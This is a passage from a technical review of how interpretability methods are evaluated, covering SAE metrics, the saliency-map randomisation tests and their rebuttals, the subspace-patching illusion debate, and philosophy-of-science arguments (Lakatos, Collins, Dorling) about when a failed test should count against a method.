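A bad metric produces a false failure when the correct answer does not get the best score. Keeping only the 11 SAEs with the highest SCR scores would have discarded a perfect one. Reconstruction error can cause the same mistake. In the low-L0 experiment, the SAE with the true directions had nearly twice the squared error of the trained one. In both cases, a researcher who improved an SAE could see its score fall and abandon the improvement. A metric with a low ceiling causes a milder version of this error, because a real improvement leaves the score unchanged.

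A false pass happens when a wrong or empty answer scores well. Random weights reached 0.74 on sparse probing, and SAEs on random networks had good autointerp scores. The risk is greatest when researchers use chance as the baseline, since a random SAE can score far above chance.

The two errors need different controls, because a metric's result on one kind of control is no evidence about its result on the other. Shuffling the decoder could not have exposed SCR's main fault, since the shuffled SAE scored close to zero, as it should. The hand-written SAE could not have shown that autointerp scores don't depend on the decoder, even on a testbed with text, because a perfect SAE ought to score well.

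If SCR is unfit to show that an SAE failed, high SCR scores don't support other SAE designs either. Anyone who blames the metric for a bad result should therefore recheck the good results that depend on it, including their own.

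## Two disputed failures: saliency maps and subspace patching

Researchers used randomised networks to test explanations of image classifiers years before Heap and colleagues used them to test SAE scores. In 2018, researchers concluded from one such test that some popular methods produce explanations that don't depend on the network they are supposed to explain. In 2023, another group made a related criticism of a method for finding meaningful directions inside language models. Both criticisms drew replies arguing that the test was at fault, several of them from people who had developed the criticised methods.

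### Maps that should depend on the network

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it matters to a classifier's output. The simplest map is the gradient, $\partial S / \partial x$, which measures how fast the class score $S$ changes with each pixel value in $x$. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, and researchers often chose methods whose maps looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can mislead, because the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, looks very similar to some saliency maps.

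Their main test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and draws the map again. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change a great deal. They started with the layer closest to the output and worked down until every weight was random, comparing each new map with the original. They also randomised single layers. They mainly tested Inception v3, which classifies photographs from ImageNet, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

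| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in the pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their average gradients | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Map looks similar, but signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged on a path from a blank image, times the pixel's difference from it | Map looks similar, but signs change |
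| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative signals removed at each ReLU | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Failed |

Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient in one step. When the signal travels back from the output, a ReLU unit normally passes it on if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal itself to be positive:

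$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;R^{l+1},$$

where $f^l$ is the unit's activation and $R$ is the backward signal. On a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the one for a network with completely random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in four ways. Two were Spearman correlations, which compare how the maps rank the pixels, one using the original scores and the other their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth was a correlation between the edge patterns in the two maps. To see how unrelated maps score, they compared random noise with the gradient maps for 50 images. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

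### Whether the sign of a score counts

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and trained networks produce visually and quantitatively similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the developers of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about*, whose full title includes the workshop paper's. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), the note's main result is that integrated gradients fails the test when scores are taken as absolute values but passes when they keep their signs.

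The sign matters because the scores in integrated gradients add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the blank one. A pixel's score is positive if the pixel raised the output and negative if it lowered the output.

An original calculation shows how much the absolute value can hide. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white, with value 1, and the rest are black, with value 0. Two unrelated networks have independent random gradients, equally likely to be positive or negative. In both gradient × input maps, every black pixel scores exactly zero and the white pixels score at random. The rank correlation between the signed maps is zero on average. After taking absolute values, all the black pixels tie for last place in both maps. If $p$ is the share of white pixels, the correlation becomes

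$$\frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p) + p^2},$$

which is 0.98 for $p = 0.2$. The absolute score says the maps are nearly identical because both come from the same image, although the networks have nothing in common.

In the full paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported correlations both with and without absolute values. Without absolute values, the correlation for integrated gradients and gradient × input dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues also found that the correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero after they randomised only the last layer. Every method they tested that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

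The apparent insensitivity of integrated gradients was therefore a testbed artifact caused by the metric. But Adebayo and colleagues' warning about judging the maps by eye still holds. In an absolute-value map, a viewer could make out the shape of a bird after several stages of randomisation, and could easily mistake the map for a real explanation.

### Images with only one thing to highlight

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed the failure to the test images. An MNIST image contains a single digit on a blank background, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, and the two maps would then look alike even if the method described both networks perfectly. Most ImageNet photographs also have one central object.

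They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to compare maps. Their revised test averages over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \left(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\right)\Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S(x; M)$ is now the saliency map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original test corresponds to using only natural tasks.

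They then built tasks in which the trained and random networks should attend to different things. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. One network learned to identify the addition and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. On the same image, guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from the random network's. In another task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A network fine-tuned to about 77% accuracy produced a map that covered only the relevant photograph, while an untrained network's map covered both.

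These tasks are a positive control, because the experimenter knows which object the network must use. Guided backpropagation gave the right answer, and an edge detector couldn't have done so, because it would draw the same map for every network. The evidence is limited, though, because Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than similarity scores, and averaging over tasks lets a method pass if its map changes on only one of them. They acknowledge their condition may be too weak to distinguish between methods. They also accept the original test's principle that a method that ignores the network is useless for explaining it.

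### A test that rewards noise

Binder and colleagues found that two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which several of them had helped to develop, did badly on a test that randomised the network's weights. But both methods did much better than gradient methods on an occlusion test, which blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how far the network's confidence fell. The researchers ran both tests on three networks with 1,000 ImageNet images.

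Some of the conflict comes from the similarity score. For a pair of matching patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the patches' average values, and the other is

$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A, B) + c}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + c},$$

where cov is the covariance between the patches, var is the variance within each, and $c$ is a small constant. If either map is random noise, the covariance is about zero and the whole score is close to zero. Since the test rewards dissimilar maps, a method that produced fresh noise every time would get an almost perfect result. Adebayo and colleagues' calibration had already contained this fact, as gradient maps had an average SSIM of 0.00027 with noise. Gradients in deep ReLU networks often resemble noise themselves, so the plain gradient's success may partly come from its noisiness.

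The other part of the conflict comes from the layers that randomisation leaves intact. While the lower layers keep their trained weights, the network is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained layers and $g$ the randomised ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so a correct map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of the VGG-16 network, surfaces such as a lake and grass stayed irrelevant, and much of the detail in the objects stayed relevant.

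Strongly active features also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of activations is at least $K$ times larger than another, and a randomised unit adds up both groups with random weights. If the larger group makes a positive contribution, the chance that the smaller group matches it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n_{\text{large}}}},$$

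where the $n$ terms are the sizes of the groups. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. It rises to 25% if the small activations outnumber the large ones by 100 to 1, so the effect depends on having enough strong features.

Randomising one layer of a network with skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer, may hardly change the output. Binder and colleagues found that the scores for ResNet-34's 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores after randomisation, so an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong.

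They conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest scoring only the pixels that the network responds to, and leaving out the part of an explanation that passes through skip connections. They admit that the test would lose its generality, because both changes would make it depend on the architecture.

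Their occlusion test has weaknesses too. Blurring produces unnatural images, as they acknowledge, and it also removes edges, which guided backpropagation tends to highlight. Their comparison has no edge detector as a negative control, so it is hard to tell how much of guided backpropagation's good result reflects the network rather than the image.

### What remains of the verdict on guided backpropagation

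None of these replies fully explains the original result for guided backpropagation. Binder and colleagues' argument depends on lower layers keeping their trained weights, but Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer and still saw almost no change. Yona and Greenfeld's argument covers images with one main object. It means the result no longer proves that the method ignores networks in general, but it doesn't explain why a completely random network produces such a detailed picture.

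Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, concluded that guided backpropagation and a similar method, DeconvNet, partially recover the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision. This helps explain why the methods' maps are easy to recognise but change little when the researcher asks about a different class.

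Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, examined a wider group of methods that modify backpropagation, and found that many of them suffer from what they call convergence. A simplified example, not taken from their paper, conveys the idea. Suppose each layer mixes a two-part backward signal with the non-negative matrix

$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

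A signal that starts as (1, 0) becomes about (0.506, 0.494) after four layers, and one that starts as (0, 1) becomes (0.494, 0.506). The starting signals were as different as possible, but the maps at the bottom are nearly identical. Ordinary gradients can include negative terms that cancel positive ones, and Sixt and colleagues state that the problem arises only when a method modifies backpropagation. Gradient methods and black-box methods avoid it, though they may have other faults.

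The theory and the espresso experiment are compatible if a guided backpropagation map mostly reflects which parts of the image activate the network. Training can teach the network to ignore the baboon, which would remove the baboon from the map, but the map would still show little about why the network chose one class over another. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) makes a similar proposal. It accepts that modified backpropagation methods are insensitive to the weights in these tests, and treats their maps as pictures of the information a network uses rather than as scores for each pixel.

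The strongest criticism of guided backpropagation, that it is independent of the model, is therefore too broad. Its maps are still poor evidence about what a network learned or why it chose a particular class, because a random network can often produce much the same picture. Passing the test is also weaker evidence for the gradient method than it seemed.

Researchers still use the original results and scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails sanity checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low absolute rank correlations after randomisation and infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low correlations cannot support that conclusion, because noise also produces them.

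### The test's own false-alarm rate

A test of interpretability methods can give the wrong result for a method, just as a medical test can for a patient. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound methods that it fails. Suppose half of all saliency methods are sound and the test fails 90% of the unsound ones. If it also fails 10% of the sound ones, a method that fails has a 90% chance of being unsound. If it fails 40% of the sound ones, that chance drops to 69%.

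The rate depends on the images, the layers that researchers randomise and the similarity score. On MNIST it could be high, because even a perfect method may draw the same digit for both networks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly argues that a failure applies to a particular combination of method and task and doesn't show that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

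Estimating the rate requires methods already known to be sound. Adebayo and colleagues had one in a simple case, since the gradient of a linear model equals its weights and so must change when they do. For deep networks, they had an edge detector as an example of an insensitive method but no method known to be sound. Artificial tasks such as Yona and Greenfeld's could supply the missing cases, because researchers can construct the correct map by hand and check whether the test would accept it.

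### Patching along a learned direction

Ordinary activation patching replaces the whole output of a component. If a feature is a direction shared across many neurons, replacing everything is too crude, so researchers also patch along a single direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they measure how far the activations from prompts A and B extend along it, $p_A = v \cdot a_A$ and $p_B = v \cdot a_B$. They then run the network on prompt B with the activation

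$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v.$$

The components perpendicular to $v$ keep their values from prompt B. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction $v$ along which patching changes the network's answer in the intended way. A successful patch seems to show that the network stores the feature along $v$.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a successful subspace patch can produce an "interpretability illusion". The patch needs a direction whose activation differs between the two prompts and can affect the output. But a single direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated directions, a "disconnected" one that carries the information without affecting the output and a "dormant" one that can affect the output but whose activation normally doesn't change.

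Their example is a network that copies its input. An input $x$ produces the hidden values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output does not depend on $h_1$, so $h_1$ is disconnected. The value $h_2$ is always zero but would affect the output if it changed, so it is dormant. Only $h_3$ carries the signal from input to output.

Suppose the network runs on $x = 1$ and receives a patch from a run on $x' = 5$. Patching $h_3$ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, even though $h_3$ is unchanged. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and writes half of it into $h_2$, where the output weight doubles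 it.

Transformer MLPs have many dimensions where this could occur. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the IOI task, where the model must identify which of two names appears twice. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name to later heads. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

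They used DAS to find a position direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer. To check for the illusion, they removed the part of each direction that later computation can't read and patched along the rest. For the residual stream, they approximated the readable part as the part that three of the later heads could read. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. Removal above 100% means the patch reversed the average preference.

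| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the residual-stream direction kept almost all of it. These tests used names and sentence templates that DAS had not seen. In a negative control with random matrices in place of the MLP's weights, there was still a direction with an even stronger effect. An MLP that has learned nothing can't store the position of a name, so a successful patch in an MLP is weak evidence that the MLP stores anything.

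They found the same pattern in a larger model, GPT2-XL, when patching it to change facts, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also connected the result to fact editing, which changes one of a model's weight matrices to replace a stored fact. Earlier work had found that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, and activating a dormant direction would explain why.

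### Whether the illusion test rejects good directions

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, object that the test would reject directions that everyone considers correct. In the copying network, $h_3$ is the obvious correct direction. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so $h_3$ splits into a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When Wu and colleagues patched along the readable part, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect, so $h_3$ would count as an illusion under the test.

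This result depends on leaving the readable part unscaled. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, but Wu and colleagues used the readable part at its original length of about 0.45. They note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale it, and claim that this would make the supposed illusion larger. A calculation done for this report gives the opposite result. Rescaled to length 1, the readable part is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. Patching along it changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is $3.2 + 1.8 = 5$, so the correct direction keeps its whole effect and passes.

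The illusory direction also passes the test. Its readable part points the same way as the correct direction's, because a network with one output has only one readable direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one keeps only 20%, so the test would count more heavily against the correct direction. Neither version of the test correctly separates the two directions in the example meant to illustrate the illusion.

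| Direction in the copying network | Output with full patch | Readable part, not rescaled | Readable part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction ($h_3$) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Illusory direction ($h_1$ with $h_2$) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

A real MLP has hundreds of readable directions, so rescaling doesn't guarantee a pass. The results on GPT-2 Small are also less vulnerable to this objection because the residual-stream direction, used as a positive control, passed. But one accepted direction is weak evidence of how often the test would reject others.

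Wu and colleagues also make a broader point that holds regardless of the arithmetic. A network's activations can have components in the disconnected dimensions, so a correct direction can have a large disconnected part. Such a part therefore isn't enough to show that a direction is an illusion. A patch that creates hidden values the network never produces on its own isn't enough either. In the copying network, natural activations always have the form $(x, 0, x)$, but even the patch along the correct direction produces $(1, 0, 5)$.

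### Training and scoring the patches

Wu and colleagues argue that the examples of the illusion in real models come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and scored the patches. The MLP patch switched only 4.2% of answers, whereas Wu and colleagues' own work with DAS routinely reaches far higher values, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in another model. They interpret the 4.2% result as a failure to find any structure, in which case there would be no illusion to explain.

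They also criticise the measure of preference removed. If a patch lowers a model's probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured drop is about 50%, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. The example is valid, but it describes a model that was nearly undecided. GPT-2 Small favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average in this task, and removing 46.7% of that preference on the logarithmic scale would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. The model would still give the same answer, but the effect is substantial. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often share a signal, so three patches of this size together would change the answer.

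The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer, which would not show how the model stores facts. DAS has learned parameters, so it needs separate training and test examples. Reusing the same pair was a set-up error if the aim was to judge DAS as its developers recommend using it. It is less of a problem for the narrower claim that a successful patch can exist in a layer that doesn't store the fact, and it doesn't affect the IOI experiment, which used held-out data.

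### What both sides accept

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and got nearly the same results. Their direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched 70% of answers, and their direction in the MLP switched 4%. Both groups therefore agree that DAS can find a real position signal in the residual stream and that the MLP contributes little of it.

They also agree that the copying network has no single correct description. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden layer's axes turns the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal, and Wu and colleagues use the same point to argue that several explanations can be valid at once. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. They consider these separate units because attention heads and MLPs appear to have different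 functions.

The two groups still disagree about the MLP direction. It could be one of two directions that carry the position signal and normally cancel each other out, so patching only one reveals its effect. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because their argument predicts such a direction in any MLP between two communicating components, whatever its weights. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported example of such cancellation as an interesting discovery about the network, and they object to the word "illusion". The random-weights control supports Makelov and colleagues, since a direction that exists without training isn't evidence of something the MLP learned.

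Makelov and colleagues still recommend patching along a direction at a point that all the information must pass through, especially in the residual stream, and confirming the result with other experiments. How researchers choose the direction also matters. The same three researchers later built supervised feature dictionaries from differences between average activations. Such a difference can't include a dormant direction, because the activations don't vary along it, while DAS can include one whenever that makes the patch work better.

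## When blaming the testbed is justified

Blaming the test was justified for integrated gradients and partly justified for DAS. But anyone whose method fails can blame the test, because rejecting one of the four auxiliary assumptions is always enough to explain the failure without faulting the method.

### Rescues that predict something new

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagined how far such a defence could go. A physicist uses Newton's theory to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, but the planet strays from it. He suggests that an unseen second planet is pulling the first off course, and asks for a telescope powerful enough to find the second. The telescope finds nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the second planet. A satellite finds no cloud, and he suggests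 that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments, still without doubting Newton's theory.

Someone defending an SAE after a poor result could blame the dictionary size, then the L0, then the optimizer, then the threshold for counting a feature as found. Any of these might be the true cause.

Because no experiment can force the physicist to stop, Lakatos asked what makes a change to a theory legitimate. The changed theory must keep the old one's successes and predict a fact that the old one gave no reason to expect. A series of such changes is progressive if some of the new predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. Postulating Neptune was progressive because astronomers could look for the planet, and they found it. Lakatos's example of an empty explanation comes from a Molière play, in which doctors say that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Calling a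 testbed "unrealistic" is equally empty unless the critic names the unrealistic property that caused the failure.

Some attempts to defend a method after an apparent failure meet this standard. If Othello-GPT stores pieces as "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white, then editing its activations along those directions should change the moves it predicts, and it did. Bad descriptions are a weaker explanation for why SAEs steered poorly in AxBench. If they were the cause, choosing the latents that best detected each concept should have improved steering, but it improved only detection. The later explanation that some latents mainly affect the output held up better, since latents with high output scores did steer well.

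Lakatos's standard is still fairly easy to satisfy. Mayo (1996) points out in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that Lakatos conceded that scientists can defend any "hard core", the central claims they refuse to give up, in a progressive way. Part of the difficulty is that a confirmed prediction may support only the auxiliary assumption. The hypothesis that SCR penalises good SAEs could yield many correct predictions about SCR without providing any evidence that SAEs find real features.

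Lakatos's standard also works slowly. He thought scientists can recognise crucial evidence only in hindsight, once a better theory exists, but a researcher choosing a method has to decide now.

### The experimenters' regress

Scientists test an instrument by checking whether it gives the right answer. When nobody knows the right answer, they can only get it by using a working instrument. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

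Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to detect about seven signals a day from the vibrations of a large aluminium bar. Six other experiments found nothing. But according to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's account, Weber criticised all six, and some of Weber's critics found fault with five of them. Physicists could not use the results to decide whether there were detectable waves until they agreed on which detectors worked.

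Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, replied that calibration breaks the circle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), he describes how Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them. Neither Weber nor his critics could detect such pulses with Weber's method of analysis. The critics also tried Weber's method on their own data, in case it was better at finding real waves, and still found none. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals from two detectors whose recordings were four hours apart.

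Collins answered that calibration works only if the substitute signal affects the detector in nearly the same way as the real one. Weber could have denied that it did, because a pulse at one end of a bar is different from a wave acting on the whole bar. Franklin considers the case unusual. He writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the substitute is clearly adequate in most experiments, and that physicists make a considerable effort to establish that it is when there is doubt.

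A ground-truth testbed is also a substitute for the real signal. Evaluating an interpretability method is closer to Joseph Weber's search for gravitational waves than to an ordinary experiment, because nobody has a confirmed list of a language model's features to compare with the planted ones. Researchers therefore have to argue that the testbed resembles a language model in the ways that matter to the method. But anyone who defends a method by denying the resemblance has to explain why it would miss known features and still find unknown ones. If the explanation is that real features overlap less, other researchers can reduce the overlap in the testbed and check whether the method then finds the planted features.

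If a testbed is too unlike a language model for a method's failure on it to count as evidence, a pass usually doesn't count either. The exception is a testbed that is harder for the method than a language model is, where a pass is good evidence even though a failure is weak evidence.

Some claims avoid the regress. Collins accepted that people could agree on whether a certain type of laser worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete. Steering is similar, since anyone can read a model's output and judge whether it now mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. But there is no equally plain demonstration that an SAE has found the features a model uses.

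### How far a failure should lower belief

Bayes's theorem gives a way to divide the blame between the method and the test. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real method. Suppose a researcher gives the method a 0.7 chance of being sound ($M$) and, independently, gives the auxiliary assumptions a 0.6 chance of all holding ($A$). The test fails with probability 0.05 if both are true, 0.8 if only the method is sound, and 0.95 if the method is unsound. The chance that a sound method fails is then

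$$P(F \mid M) = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.35,$$

and after a failure the probability that the method is sound is

$$P(M \mid F) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.35}{0.7 \times 0.35 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.46.$$

The failure also lowers the probability that all the auxiliary assumptions hold, from 0.6 to about 0.36. In the table, one part of the example changes at a time.

| Situation | Belief in the method after a failure |
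|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.46 |
| Researchers have checked the auxiliary assumptions, raising their probability to 0.95 | 0.18 |
| An unsound method fails only half the time | 0.62 |
| No method can pass, sound or not | 0.70, unchanged |

How often an unsound method would fail matters a great deal, as the philosopher Jon Dorling showed with an example from astronomy. Laplace seemed to have explained the moon's long-term acceleration with Newton's theory until Adams found a mistake in his calculation. The observations then counted against the theory, but astronomers lost little confidence in it. They gave up the assumption that other influences, such as tidal friction, were too small to matter.

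In his 1979 analysis, Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. After the failed prediction, the theory fell only to about 0.897, while the auxiliary fell to about 0.003. The theory lost so little because nearly all its serious rivals also failed to predict the speeding-up. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of the probability given to rivals belonged to theories that would predict it. The theory keeps most of its probability even when it starts out less probable than the auxiliary. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982), priors of 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary become 0.56 and 0.067.

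An interpretability method does not have this protection, because the alternative hypothesis, that the method does not work, predicts a failed test very well. Dorling makes a similar contrast with the social sciences, where plausible rivals often predict the result that contradicts a theory. For example, Marx expected workers' living standards to decline under capitalism, and many rival theories could easily explain why they rose.

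The philosopher Michael Strevens, in a 2001 paper on the Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses, isolated the effect of learning only that the theory and its auxiliaries are not all true. When the two are independent, the result is

$$P(M \mid \text{not both}) = P(M)\,\frac{1 - P(A)}{1 - P(M)\,P(A)}.$$

This gives 0.48 with the original numbers and 0.10 with well-checked auxiliaries. Under this formula, the initially more probable hypothesis always loses the smaller share of its probability. Dorling's result differs because he also accounts for how well the rivals predict the observation.

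The weakness of all these calculations is that someone has to choose the starting probabilities. A committed defender who starts with 0.99 for the method and 0.3 for the auxiliaries ends at 0.98 for the method after the same failure, without breaking any rule of probability. According to Hartmann, Mayo called Dorling's solution "Dorling's Homework Problem", which fits because a homework problem supplies the numbers. Dorling required that the conclusion hold under any reasonable change in the starting probabilities. In interpretability it often will not, so it is better to collect evidence that changes the probabilities for both sides.

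### Six checks

Each of the following checks supplies such evidence, either by raising confidence in the auxiliary assumptions or by finding the one that failed.

1. Declare the intended regime before the test. Researchers should write down the conditions the method needs and how they will measure them, such as the overlap between directions or the number of active features per dimension. Any testbed differs from a language model in dozens of ways, so after a failure it is easy to find a difference to blame.

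2. Run positive and negative controls. Physicists test a new spectrometer on hydrogen, whose spectrum they already know. They also look for known contamination. If they had to mix a sample with oil, the oil's spectrum should appear in the result, and its absence would mean that the instrument had missed something. The counterpart for an interpretability metric is to damage an SAE deliberately and check that the score falls.

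3. Show that some method can pass. Physicists designed one of the experiments that searched for weak neutral currents, a type of particle interaction, to record only events that produced a muon. Neutral currents do not produce the high-energy muon it required, so the experiment could not have found them however well it ran. In interpretability, a hand-written solution shows that a perfect score is possible. It takes an unsupervised method to show that the score is possible without the labels.

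4. Vary the suspected factor and see whether the failure follows it. If overlap caused the failure, the method should improve steadily as researchers reduce the overlap and hold everything else constant. If the failure stays the same, overlap was not the cause. Changing several things at once may improve the score but can't identify the fault.

5. Repair the fault and rerun the test. In the worked example, belief in the method stood at 0.46 after the first failure. Suppose the repaired test's auxiliary assumptions have a 0.95 chance of holding, and the two results are independent once it is settled whether the method is sound. A pass then raises belief to about 0.94, and another failure lowers it to about 0.07. Either result is worth more than further argument about the original test.

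6. Confirm the result on a trained model. The testbed should suggest a specific pattern that researchers can look for in a network they did not build, as with the gaps that feature absorption leaves in a general latent.

Repairing a test is also open to abuse. In the example, an unsound method passes a test 5% of the time. If its defenders try ten independent repairs and stop at the first success, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. They should therefore report every repair they tried and confirm a success on new data.

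The checks apply to passes as well as failures. Einstein and de Haas measured the gyromagnetic ratio of the electron, a constant that relates its magnetism to its rotation, and stopped looking for errors when their result matched their theory. Later measurements established a different value. An interpretability researcher who examines the testbed only after a bad score makes the same mistake.

### The cases compared

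The table gives the check that provided the most information in each case, or the one still missing.

| Case | Most informative check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on compiled models | Regime: the networks have no superposition | Failure would be weak evidence against SAEs |
| ACDC on two compiled programs | Repair: ACDC recovered both circuits when the answer key matched the ablation | Testbed artifact |
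| EAP on the InterpBench networks | Missing: a test on networks with larger gradients | Unsettled |
| Three SAE designs in Korznikov and colleagues' constant setting | Another method passed: TopK found 99.9% of the features | Failure stands, cause unknown |
| Feature absorption | Varying: it appeared when one feature depended on another, and trained models had the same pattern | Method failure |
| Feature hedging | Varying: a second latent removed it, and trained models had similar effects | Method failure in narrow SAEs |
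| Composed features with equal strengths | Another method could not pass: the activations do not identify the answer key | Testbed artifact |
| Composed features with independent strengths | Another method could pass: the activations identify the axes | Fair evidence against the L1 penalty |
| Othello-GPT's board | Repair: new labels worked, and editing the activations confirmed them | Board is linear after all; probes were right about colour |
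| APD on compressed computation | Varying: the network's advantage disappeared without the mixing term | Pass lost much of its value |
| SAEs with too low an L0 | Varying: the features changed with the L0, and tests on trained models agreed | Set-up error if users could detect it |
| Superposition in an unfinished toy network | Negative control, then repair: longer training removed it | Set-up error |
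| SAE steering in AxBench | Missing: the other methods rerun on the same selected concepts | Original result partly stands |
| SCR in Chanin's audit | Positive control: a perfect SAE ranked below 11 trained ones | Metric at fault |
| Integrated gradients on randomised networks | Repair: keeping the signs of the scores made the similarity vanish | Testbed artifact |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive control: it found the relevant object in designed tasks | Criticism narrowed, not refuted |
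| Patching along a learned direction in an MLP | Negative control: random weights also had an effective direction | Warning stands, interpretation disputed |

The unsettled cases usually lack a test that changes only one factor. Researchers also rarely declare the regime in advance, though Tracr's developers did so in their warning. Most other arguments about the regime came after someone had published a disappointing score. They may still be right, but they need stronger support from the remaining checks.

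### Failing a claim and failing a use

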